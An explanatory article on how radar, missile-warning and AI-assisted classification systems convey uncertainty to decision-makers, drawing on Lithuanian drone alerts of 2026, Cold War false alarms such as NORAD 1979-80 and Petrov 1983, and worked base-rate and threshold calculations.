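# How AI Sensing Systems Should Report Ambiguous Intrusions to Human Decision-Makers

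## From sensor signal to decision

Air surveillance systems turn signals from radars, cameras, microphones and satellites into reports that officials use to decide whether to warn residents, close an airport, send up fighter jets or order pilots to fire. Many of the signals are ambiguous. A small drone, a flock of birds and a weather balloon can produce similar radar echoes, and a faulty sensor can register an object where there is none. Artificial intelligence (AI), mostly software trained on labelled examples, now helps sort these signals. Officials often have only minutes to decide and no access to the raw signal, so their decisions depend heavily on whether the report states how uncertain the finding is.

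### Lithuania, 13 to 15 September 2026

Lithuania, a NATO member that borders Belarus and Russia's Kaliningrad region, had a false alarm and a real intrusion within two days.

At 12:59 on Sunday 13 September, the authorities announced a possible air threat in Vilnius city and the Vilnius, Trakai and Elektrėnai districts. NATO fighter pilots sent to check the object found a flock of birds. The alert ended at 13:37, according to Daily Baltic's *Fighters identify radar contacts as flock of birds in Lithuania* (2026), which summarises reporting by the public broadcaster LRT. Xinhua's *Air alert in Vilnius lifted* (2026) reports that Vilnius Airport, which had suspended flights, reopened at about 13:52. The National Crisis Management Centre, the government's coordinating body for emergencies, explained that in early radar data "the signatures of birds and unmanned aircraft can be similar". Its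 head, Vilmantas Vitkauskas, said that "everyone can relax", provided the radar readings did not change.

Around midnight on Tuesday 15 September the military detected another object. Residents of Vilnius, Trakai and Elektrėnai, and later of Kaunas County, received text messages telling them to take shelter immediately, according to Lrytas' *Kaunas provided more information on the downed drone* (2026). At about 00:20 Italian fighters identified the object as a drone and shot it down. It was the first shoot-down of a drone over Lithuania. The military's statement was guarded: "We will not rush to conclusions" (Daily Baltic, *Lithuanian military withholds conclusions after drone shot down*, 2026). Officials first placed the shoot-down near Navasiolkai, in the Alytus district, then corrected this to Pratkūnai, in the Kaišiadorys district. The defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, said the drone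 carried an explosive, according to Sytas and Laizans' *Italian NATO jet downs drone in Lithuania* (2026).

A third object drew less attention abroad than the other two but caused more argument in Lithuania. Air force radars detected it near Varėna at 04:05 on the Sunday, nearly nine hours before the birds, and it crossed Lithuania towards Kaliningrad. Nobody warned residents or scrambled jets. Vitkauskas said that the object had held a steady course under continuous monitoring and that officials had not considered it a threat, according to Daily Baltic's *Minister questions response to unidentified object crossing Lithuania* (2026). The minister objected: "It is better to respond preventively and make sure the threat was not real."

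In less than 48 hours, radar contacts that nobody could initially identify led, in different cases, to no action, a false alarm and a missile launch.

### Where information drops out along the chain

A radar emits radio pulses and measures the echoes that come back. An object behind a hill or below the horizon returns no echo, and a small drone built largely of wood or foam returns a weak one. On 17 May 2026 the Lithuanian military failed to spot a drone that came down in the Utena district. Some of the debris, near Pratkūnai, appeared to be wood. Residents reported the drone (LRT, *Defence minister presses Air Force on radar gaps after drone crash*, 2026), and a man mowing his lawn found the wreckage (LRT, *Drone that crashed in Lithuania carried explosives, police say*, 2026). Later steps in the chain cannot make up for a missed detection, because the operator has nothing on the screen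 to question.

When an echo comes back, software compares it with the background noise. If the echo exceeds a set threshold (the level above which a system alerts or a person acts), the software registers a detection, which is a judgement that something is there. The software often passes on only this judgement, and may leave out how far the echo exceeded the threshold and all the echoes that fell just short.

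The software then links detections that it attributes to one moving object into a track, which gives the object's speed and heading. The grouping can be wrong. A flock can appear as one object, and one drone can appear as two if the radar loses it and picks it up again. A track can also end for no known reason. On 20 May an object over the Vilnius area disappeared from radar, and officials did not know where it had gone, according to Newswav's *Lithuanian leaders rush to bunkers as air raid siren sounds in Vilnius*. A day later two suspected drones vanished from radar in the north-east. Officials concluded that they had either crashed or left the country, and a search that ended on 25 May found nothing, according to LRT's *Lithuania ends drone search in north-east regions* (2026). "Track lost" means only that the system is no longer following the object, so an operator who reports it as "the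 object has gone" is adding a conclusion that the radar data do not establish.

Classification, the judgement of what kind of thing the object is, caused the trouble on 13 September. The minister explained that the object was moving fast enough to resemble a drone, and that a flock of birds can reach the same speed and give a corresponding reflection, as Daily Baltic's *Defense minister demands answers after drone incident* (2026) reports. AI classifiers try to do better by using finer features:

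- Radar classifiers can analyse the small frequency shifts that moving parts add to an echo. Propeller blades produce fast, regular shifts, and beating wings produce slower ones.
- Camera classifiers work from shape and movement in visible or infrared images, and cloud can defeat them.
- Sound classifiers pick out the noise of an engine or rotor, which wind and traffic can mask.

Such a classifier typically gives a score to every class it has learned, for example 0.55 for drone, 0.40 for bird and 0.05 for balloon. If the screen shows only the word "drone", the operator can't see that "bird" also scored high. A classifier without an "unknown" option will also assign an object to one of its existing classes even if that kind of object was not in its training data. The officials whom Lrytas and Daily Baltic quoted on the September events mentioned radar and pilots but not AI, so the bird alert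 is evidence of how hard the task is, not of how well AI performs it.

Combining sensors should help, and it might have done so with the object near Varėna. Radars picked up the object at 04:05, and it left Lithuanian airspace at 04:25. But people in the area had posted messages about a passing aircraft at 03:17 and 03:29, some with recordings of the sound, according to Lrytas' *Dėl jautrioje vietoje prazvimbusio objekto* (2026). Either the radars picked up the object more than half an hour late, or there were two objects, or some of the reported times were wrong. Fusion software, which merges data from several sensors into one picture and increasingly relies on machine learning, could have compared a microphone's recording with the radar track and flagged the mismatch.

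A merged picture could also have hidden a disagreement between sensors, because it commonly shows one symbol with one label and does not indicate which sensors contributed. Even agreement can be weak evidence, since two classifiers that draw on the same radar will tend to share its errors. Lithuania is moving towards such a merged picture. LRT reported in May that the minister wanted to link all available radars into one network, with full integration before 2030, and that the air force was to test Lithuanian software connecting short-range radars with drone interceptors.

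From this point on, people cause most of the loss of information. An operator describes what the screen shows in a spoken or typed message, and a commander uses that message to decide on jets, alerts and weapons. On 15 September, about twenty minutes passed between detection and shoot-down. Such a short interval encourages short messages, and the easiest things to leave out are the alternatives ("could be birds") and the grounds for the judgement ("one radar, no visual contact").

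An uncertain finding may be reported as fact by the time it reaches a political leader. The military stated that it did not have enough data to determine what the Varėna object was. On Monday 14 September, Vitkauskas said it was still unclear whether it had been a drone. The same day the minister, in Daily Baltic's paraphrase, said it was known that the drone had flown from Belarus to Russia. He may have had information that Vitkauskas lacked. If he did not, the uncertainty was lost somewhere between the radar room and the press. Language models, the software behind chatbots, can now draft summaries for commanders and ministers, and they could routinely make the same mistake by turning "possible drone" in the body of a log into "drone" in the headline of a briefing.

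### Four outcomes

An alarm system is right when it raises an alarm for a real intrusion or raises none when there is no intrusion. It can also make two kinds of error: a false alarm, which is an alarm without a real intrusion, and a miss, which is a real intrusion that raises no alarm.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Real intrusion** | Correct alarm: the drone of 15 September | Miss: the drone that crashed on 17 May |
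| **No real intrusion** | False alarm: the birds of 13 September | Correct silence: every flock that passes without an alert |

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error and increases the other. If commanders lower it, some misses become correct alarms, and some correct silences become false alarms. It is easy to forget how many correct silences there are because the news never reports them.

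The object near Varėna is hard to place in the table. If it was a drone, the radar worked but the country still had a miss, because the detection led to no alarm. Officials could answer that they had judged the object harmless and were right not to raise an alarm. Whether the case counts as a miss depends on whether a "real intrusion" means any unauthorised aircraft or only a dangerous one. The two definitions give different error rates from the same record, so whoever runs a warning system has to choose one before counting errors.

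Some alarms cannot be classed as real or false. Lrytas lists five Lithuanian alerts between 20 May and 15 September 2026. One ended with a drone wreck, one with birds and one with a weather balloon, and the two in May ended with nothing found. Depending on whether the May alerts were real, the share of real alarms (their predictive value) in this very small sample was between one in five and three in five.

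Early false alarms can do different damage from later ones, because people have no experience of the system's errors and are inclined to take an alarm at face value. The alert of 20 May was the first in Lithuania to reach the red level, which signals an immediate threat to life. Government leaders went to shelters, the authorities closed the airspace over the airport, and trains stopped. Nobody has shown that the alert was false, and the measures may have been sensible given what officials knew, but they indicate how much disruption one radar contact can cause. A false alarm is more dangerous when the response is a weapon. If the pilots on 13 September had fired on the radar data alone, they would have launched a missile at birds in a densely populated district.

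Later, repeated false alarms create the opposite danger, that people respond slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. A Vilnius resident whose phone sounded on the night of 15 September had already received alerts in May, in June and on the previous Sunday, and no drone had been found after any of them. Ignoring the fourth alert, which was about an armed drone, would have been an understandable mistake. Operators are susceptible too. Someone who has reported two flocks of birds as drones has a reason to wait for one more radar sweep the next time. Public criticism, such as the minister's complaint about the silence at 04:05, counters complacency by encouraging more alarms, but it does not make them more accurate.

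### Four questions

Much of the confusion in these cases came from treating an answer to one question as an answer to another. A report on an ambiguous object has to treat four questions separately: whether something is there, what it is, what it is doing, and who sent it.

Even after jets have searched, it can remain unclear whether an object is there. In September 2025 Lithuanian radar tracked an object coming from Belarus, and ground-based air defence units also briefly picked up the signal. The fighters found nothing, according to LRT's *Vilnius Airport temporarily suspends flights after 'unidentified object' reported* (2025). That result is consistent with a sensor fault, but also with an object that was small or had already left. In bad weather, an unsuccessful search is even weaker evidence that nothing was there. Daily Baltic's *Minister demands answers over uneven drone alerts in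 Lithuania* (2026) reports that in October 2026 cloud or rain prevented pilots from seeing a suspected drone, and possible debris then turned up in a village in the Pasvalys district.

Official descriptions of detected objects have varied. For the alerts of 13 June and 13 September, the armed forces cited radar contacts with features typical of unmanned aircraft, which was true but left out the other things that share those features. During an alert on 3 October, the crisis centre said that the object resembled a drone but could also be a flock of birds, according to Daily Baltic's *Fighter jets scrambled after air threat warning in Vilnius and Ukmergė* (2026). The second wording is better because listeners will not feel misled if the pilots find birds.

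What an object carries is part of the same question and needs its own evidence. The lack of a recorded explosion does not show that an object carried no explosives, because a warhead may not have detonated. After the crash of 17 May, Vitkauskas reasoned that "it appears there were no explosives" because nobody had recorded an explosion (LRT, 2026). Police found explosives at the site the same day he was quoted.

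Sensors can measure part of what an object is doing, namely its course, height and speed, but not its purpose. Officials let the Varėna object pass because it was holding its course and not descending. That is a legitimate way to decide about an unidentified object, but it offers weak reassurance, because a drone flying to programmed coordinates can hold a steady course until it dives. Explosives do not establish a drone's purpose either. Lrytas' *Kaunas is the ongoing investigation into the downed drone* (2026) reports that Laurynas Kasčiūnas, deputy chair of the Lithuanian parliament's security and defence committee, pointed out that the armed drone of 15 September could have been on a reconnaissance flight.

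A radar track contributes little to attribution, the judgement of who launched or controls an object. The drone of 15 September entered from Belarus, which shows where it crossed the border but not who launched it. Sytas and Laizans note that Ukrainian drones have repeatedly strayed into Baltic airspace, and that Kyiv says Russian jamming steers them off course. A day after the shoot-down, the Lithuanian president called the drone "most likely" Russian, according to The Moscow Times' *Drone Downed in Lithuania Was Russian and Likely Aimed at Ukraine* (2026), while the defence ministry still officially described its origin as unknown.

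## Past false alarms and dismissed warnings

The Lithuanian alerts are recent, and officials have released little about the communications between radar operators and ministers. The record is much fuller for the American missile warning system in 1979 and 1980. That system raised several serious false alarms within a year, Congress investigated them, and the government later declassified many of the internal memos.

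Satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, and radars tracked objects in flight. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US-Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado, analysed the data. It sent its results to the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. Those three posts also received some satellite and radar data directly. When the data looked threatening or merely odd, duty officers at the four posts held a telephone conference. The lowest level was the missile display conference. A threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

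Senators Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) reports that officers held 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and the end of June 1980, prompted by changes to the sensors or by physical events they detected. Officers held another 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might threaten North America. They escalated to a threat assessment conference four times and never to a missile attack conference. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (U.S. General Accounting Office, 1981) lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980, but this is probably a mistake. Since no attack came, an officer joining any of these conferences had good reason to expect another harmless explanation.

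The count omits false information sent out by NORAD's own computers or communications equipment, which NORAD did not record before June 1980. Its spokesmen put the number of such errors at two or three a year. An error of this kind sent bomber crews running to their aircraft that June.

The first of the four threat assessment conferences took place on 3 October 1979. At four in the morning, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report that a West Coast radar indicated a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described hearing NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use the four or five minutes that remained. The duty officer considered raising the alert level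 but did not, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected a rocket body falling out of orbit.

A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track with "high confidence". Odom noted that this report was accurate, because the radar was following a decaying space object. "High confidence" seems to have meant that the equipment was working and following something real. Odom needed to know how likely the object was to be a missile, and nobody on the line told him.

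### Test data in the live system, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's main display showed a mass raid, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. A test scenario had entered the live system, and the staff could not tell from the display that the missiles were simulated. The computers automatically forwarded the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no attack.

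The defence secretary, Harold Brown, gave President Carter a detailed account, which Odom (1979) passed up to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies within sixty seconds, because they could compare the NORAD display with data that reached them directly from the sensors. Staff at NORAD began to have doubts after about a minute. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers went back to the raw satellite data and checked with radars around the country. By Brown's account, it took less than six minutes from the first alarm to establish firmly that the threat was spurious. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from the appearance of the test data. In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's emergency command aircraft, which left without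 him.

The alarm reached the White House sooner than the doubts about it. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reprints a later account by Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff. Odom woke Brzezinski to tell him that some 250 Soviet missiles were in the air, then called again to say that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems were not reporting any launches. If Gates's account is right, Odom gave the number of missiles in his first two calls but did not mention that the sensors had detected none, which officers at SAC and the Pentagon could already see.

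Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion because test software had "inexplicably" moved into the regular warning display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of tests that his staff could not replicate the failure. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

Test data appeared as real data twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980. In the second case, an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position during a planned exercise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that everyone involved knew of the error immediately. They had received 72 hours' notice of the test, warning lights were on at NORAD, and an open voice line connected all the users. Officers had good sensor data the previous November too, but they did not know that somebody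 was running a test, which would have explained the display at once.

### The faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD continuously sent a filler message to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. According to Hart and Goldwater, a failing circuit in the equipment that assembled the messages randomly replaced some of these zeros with 2s. Different posts therefore received different false warnings. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route and never showed these warnings, and NORAD could not see what it was sending out.

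The first sign came on 28 May 1980, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the reserve centre's showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, though NORAD began a technical investigation. The fault returned in the early hours of 3 June. The official accounts of that night differ by a few minutes and on some events. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, pieced together this sequence from them:

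| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | SAC's screen has cleared; crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
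| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD issues a formal "no" |
| 02:57 | The conference ends; SAC ends its alert a minute later |

Shortly after the display conference began, a screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having "already impacted", according to Brown's memorandum to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980).

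Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and the posts were seeing different things. Yet the alert lasted 33 minutes. The two senators accepted the explanation that the duty officer called the higher conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this "way too generous" and asks why nobody ended the alert before the first conference. NORAD had in effect answered "no" at 02:28 and again at 02:40, but the other posts seem to have been waiting for an answer in the prescribed form. Meanwhile, the higher conference set off its own precautions, including the Pacific take-off.

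On 6 June NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault by running its computers in the same configuration. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles. SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft, although the same equipment had produced a false warning only three days earlier. NORAD formally rejected the data within about four minutes, but SAC continued its alert until 17 minutes after the first false display.

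Officials later blamed a chip that cost less than half a dollar for putting stray 2s in the missile counts. Podvig points out that stray 2s do not fully explain a display of 6 missiles or of 9,000, and Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. The remedies did not depend on confirming the cause. NORAD changed the format of the filler message and installed a screen that showed what it was sending. SAC's duty officer had been required to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, but under most conditions he now had to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data first. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated also describes a permanently open telephone line over which one centre could overrule another's false display.

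### Five missiles, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system was in its first year of service. A siren sounded, and a large screen showed the word "launch". The system then reported four more launches. Petrov told the BBC in *Stanislav Petrov* that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The computers then changed their warning from "launch" to "missile strike".

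The satellite had probably registered sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, a US missile base in Montana and the sun were in line at the moment of the alarm. High clouds over the base could then have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor at an intensity similar to that of a missile's exhaust. Engineers had chosen the satellite's shallow viewing angle to keep such light out, but near the equinox the angle let it in. The three researchers call their explanation a guess, but it fits with the Soviet Union apparently beginning to use a second satellite the next year, which viewed the same missile fields from a very different direction.

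"Highest" therefore described a strong, clear signal. The rating did not account for whether something other than a missile could produce that signal, which the designers had not foreseen. In a 2015 interview that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Petrov said, "We built the system to rule out the possibility of false alarms". The rating also did not show that all five launch reports came from one satellite with one line of sight, so the later four added almost nothing to the first.

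Petrov had about ten minutes and little to check the alarm against. Ground radars could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, and for several minutes they picked up nothing. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. He also reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. He reported the alarm as false.

Stanislav Petrov doubted the 1983 warning partly because it showed so few missiles. His reasoning was sound that night, but it is a poor general rule. American screens falsely showed hundreds or thousands of incoming missiles in 1979 and 1980, and an officer who doubted only small attacks would have believed those warnings.

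Popular accounts probably claim too much when they credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, as does the BBC when it describes a retaliatory strike as almost certain in the political climate of the time. The alert went automatically to higher command levels, where other officers could also have recognised it as false. The Soviet Union had also organised its forces mainly to strike back after nuclear explosions on its own soil. Petrov could not count on any of this when he made his decision.

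### The Norwegian research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula correctly identified it as a rocket. But it climbed in stages, much as an American Trident missile launched from a submarine would, and Russian planners feared that a single such missile might explode at high altitude and blind their radars before a larger attack. They therefore had reason to be alarmed by even one missile, whereas Petrov had doubted a warning because it showed only five.

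Norway had notified Russia and other countries by letter weeks before the launch. The notice did not reach the radar crews, so their report lacked the one piece of information that would have explained the track. Better radar would not have prevented the false alarm. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers checked the alarm by continuing to track the rocket. By the usual account, they needed about eight minutes to see that it was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen some 24 minutes after launch. Specialists disagree about how seriously the Russian leadership took the episode.

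### Two warnings that officers explained away

The radar station at Opana, on the northern tip of Oahu, Hawaii, was due to shut down at 07:00 on 7 December 1941, but its two operators, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, kept the set running for practice. At 07:02 they saw a larger echo than any they had seen before, more than 130 miles to the north. The echo came from the first wave of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which had over 180 aircraft.

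The operators telephoned the army's information centre, where the only officer was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot with almost no training for the post. Tyler knew that American B-17 bombers were due from California on a similar bearing. On his way to work he had also heard a Honolulu radio station playing music through the night, which he understood to be a homing signal for incoming bombers. He told the operators not to worry, and nobody checked further. The first bombs fell about 45 minutes later.

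By most accounts, the operators did not tell Tyler during that telephone call that the echo could mean more than fifty aircraft, far too many for the expected flight. Tyler did not tell them about the B-17s, because the flight was secret, so they could not object that the echo was too large for that flight. His explanation was reasonable given the report he received, but it would have been much less so if the report had included an estimate of size.

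Soviet officers had hours rather than minutes to respond to Mathias Rust's flight. On 28 May 1987 Rust, an 18-year-old West German, took off from Helsinki in a small Cessna and turned towards Moscow. Soviet radars picked him up near the Estonian coast, and he did not respond to an electronic request for identification. A fighter pilot who went to investigate saw a light sports plane. Controllers did not let the pilot fire, and the fighters lost contact with the plane.

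As Rust flew on, one regional command after another took over the track and found a harmless explanation for it. Trainee pilots, who often forgot to set their identification codes, were flying near Pskov that day, so an officer had marked all traffic in the area as friendly, including Rust's plane. Further east, controllers took the Cessna for a helicopter searching the site of an earlier crash. The next command received the guess that Rust was friendly as a finding, and was not told that his plane had failed to answer an identification signal or that a pilot had seen it. Rust landed beside Red Square that evening, after more than five hours in the air, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, dismissed his defence minister.

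The officers were right to hold fire in 1987. Less than four years earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board. Their mistake was to stop trying to identify the aircraft, which they could have resumed at any point that afternoon without launching a missile.

### Did human judgement save the day?

American officials took comfort from their false alarms because people had caught the errors. Brown told Carter that the events of November 1979 were reassuring because the system's design let people override computer mistakes. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the total system had worked in June 1980 because "the human part correctly evaluated it". The story of Petrov is famous for the same reason.

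These cases are weaker evidence for trusting human judgement than they seem. They are a handful of incidents out of thousands of alarms, remembered because they ended in relief, disaster or embarrassment. Nobody has counted the ordinary occasions when an officer judged correctly, or dismissed a real object that then did no harm, so the cases cannot give a success rate for human judgement. People also made the mistakes of 1941 and 1987 with the same kind of reasoning that served Petrov well. He thought that the picture did not fit what he knew about the enemy and that an innocent cause was more likely. Tyler thought much the same in 1941, with even less evidence to contradict him.

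People also caused some of the false alarms. An operator set a switch to the wrong position in March 1980, and an employee sent Hawaii a false missile alert in 2018. SAC's first response on the night of 3 June 1980 involved little judgement, because the duty officer had a rule to follow. Hart and Goldwater defended the response as prudent, since bombers need time to escape and starting their engines does not commit anyone to an attack. That argument is fair for 3 June but weaker for 6 June, when SAC knew that the equipment was producing errors.

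Unlike Tyler, the American officers had a second source they could consult in under a minute. The satellite and radar indications appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so an officer could immediately see that they contradicted it. Petrov's second source was slow and could show only an absence of radar contacts. Six cases cannot prove that quick access to a second source caused the different outcomes, but it explains them better than the officers' character does.

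The American alarms came in relatively quiet weeks, which may also matter. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have been jumpier if the false data had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension, and might have launched bombers or worse. Some officials worried about the opposite danger, complacency. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote after November 1979 that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Brown was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data, a question that remains unanswered because no such attack is on record.

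### AI in missile warning

Computers have classified possible launches for decades. The designers of the Soviet satellite system took pride in having a computer, not a person, make the assessment that Petrov received. Machine learning could automate more of this work, such as distinguishing a missile's heat from sunlight or a fire, merging satellite and radar tracks, and summarising the result for commanders. Governments have published little about how much they use it for these tasks. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command and control but must never make the decisions.

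Several nuclear states have made commitments about human control:

- The United States, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, undertook to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.
- Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year, in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
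- President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- The US Congress wrote into the defence act of December 2024 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires positive human action.

Russia did not join any of these statements. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system through which a few officers in a bunker could order a retaliatory launch if they lost contact with the leadership and nuclear weapons were exploding. Outsiders do not know how it has changed since.

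The American and Chinese presidents spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 texts also cover "informing" that decision, which plausibly includes telling a leader that an attack is under way. None of the four commitments bars AI from processing the sensor data or specifies what the human in the loop must be able to see.

Podvig argues from the events of June 1980 that a human in the loop guarantees little. Officers with direct access to sensors that showed no attack still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. He asks the reader to imagine that they had instead received an assessment from a sophisticated AI system. Calling NORAD might not settle the matter if NORAD did not know how the assessment was produced. Nor could the officers reject it on sight, as they could a display of 220 missiles that had already landed, because an AI system's mistake may well look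 coherent. They would need the separate satellite and radar indications alongside the AI's conclusion, as officers had in 1980. An officer who received only the conclusion would satisfy the US-Chinese statement but know about as little as Tyler did.

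## Working out how likely an alarm is to be real

To estimate how likely a warning like the one William Odom received in October 1979 is to be real, an official needs three numbers. The base rate is the share of all observed objects that are real intruders. The hit rate is the share of intruders that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that it flags. Engineers can measure the last two by testing the equipment, but they can't measure the base rate that way because it depends on what is in the sky.

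Suppose that a radar system follows 10,000 tracks a day near a border, and that one of them is an intruder. The system flags 95% of intruders and 1% of harmless tracks. On average, it flags 0.95 intruders and 99.99 harmless tracks a day, so operators see about 101 alarms. The predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are real, is 0.95 ÷ 100.94, or about 0.94%.

Bayes' rule is the general form of this sum. With *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

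predictive value = *bh* ÷ (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The rule is easier to apply in odds. Before the alarm, the odds that a given track is an intruder are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, *h* ÷ *f*, which is 95 here. The new odds are 95 to 9,999, or about 1 to 105. The alarm is strong evidence, but intruders are so rare that the object is still almost certainly harmless.

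Someone who hears that a detector has a 1% false-alarm rate may conclude that 99% of its alarms are real. Even specialists make this mistake, which is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The test is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, yet a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, a result that Axelsson also found surprising.

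Axelsson studied software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. He assumed a small network that produces a million log records a day, including 20 left by intruders. Even if the software flagged all 20, only about two-thirds of its alarms would be real if it also flagged one in every 100,000 harmless records. If it flagged one in every 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms anymore.

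Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detection system more than the hit rate does, and the same is true of the radar. Raising the radar's hit rate from 95% to 100% would increase its predictive value only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while cutting its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would increase it to 8.7%. More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argued that the field still had no clear understanding of what a low false-alarm rate is.

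Silence is far more trustworthy than an alarm. The radar leaves about 9,899 tracks unflagged each day, and on average 0.05 of them are intruders, or about one in 200,000. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) points out that a low base rate makes alarms less trustworthy and silence more so, and that operators can learn from experience how far to trust each, but not the underlying hit and false-alarm rates. Operators on this border would correctly learn that alarms are nearly always false, but the radar would still miss an intruder about every 20 days.

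### Moving the threshold

The radar's software gives each track a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Its two error rates therefore depend partly on the threshold chosen. The table shows how the same radar would perform at four thresholds if the scores of intruders and of harmless tracks follow bell curves of the same width.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | False alarms a day | Predictive value |
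|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.6% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 95% | 100 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 10 | 7.5% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 1 | 37% |

On a graph with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and the hit rate up the side, these points lie on one curve, called the receiver operating characteristic. It runs from the bottom left, where the software flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. A detector that guessed at random would follow the straight diagonal. The better a detector separates intruders from everything else, the closer its curve bulges towards the top left corner, which represents catching every intruder with no false alarms. This ability to separate them is the detector's sensitivity. Operators can move along the curve in seconds by changing the threshold, but improving the curve itself requires a better sensor or better software.

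Predictive value alone is a poor guide to setting the threshold, because in the table it keeps rising as the radar misses more intruders. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same trade-off in systems that flag people who match a certain number of suspicious attributes. Requiring more matches quickly removes false alarms but eventually misses real targets too, and the predictive value approaches 100% only when the system flags almost no one.

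The table's figures are also averages, and individual alarms vary widely. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, a track that barely exceeds it has about a 0.04% chance of being an intruder, while a track with a typical intruder's score has a 21% chance. If the software reports only "alarm", the operator has to use the average of 0.94% for both.

### Adding a second sensor

Suppose a thermal camera looks at the same tracks. It flags 90% of intruders and 2% of everything else, which makes it slightly worse than the radar. If its errors are independent of the radar's, it will repeat only two of the radar's 100 false alarms. It will confirm 90% of the radar's real alarms, or 0.855 a day. When both sensors flag a track, the probability of an intruder is therefore 0.855 ÷ 2.855, or about 30%. Odds give the same result. The camera's likelihood ratio is 45, and multiplying the odds after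 a radar alarm, 95 to 9,999, by 45 gives about 0.43 to 1.

However, operators who act only when both sensors agree miss 14.5% of intruders, compared with 5% for the radar alone. If they act when either sensor raises an alarm, they miss only 0.5% but face about 298 false alarms a day.

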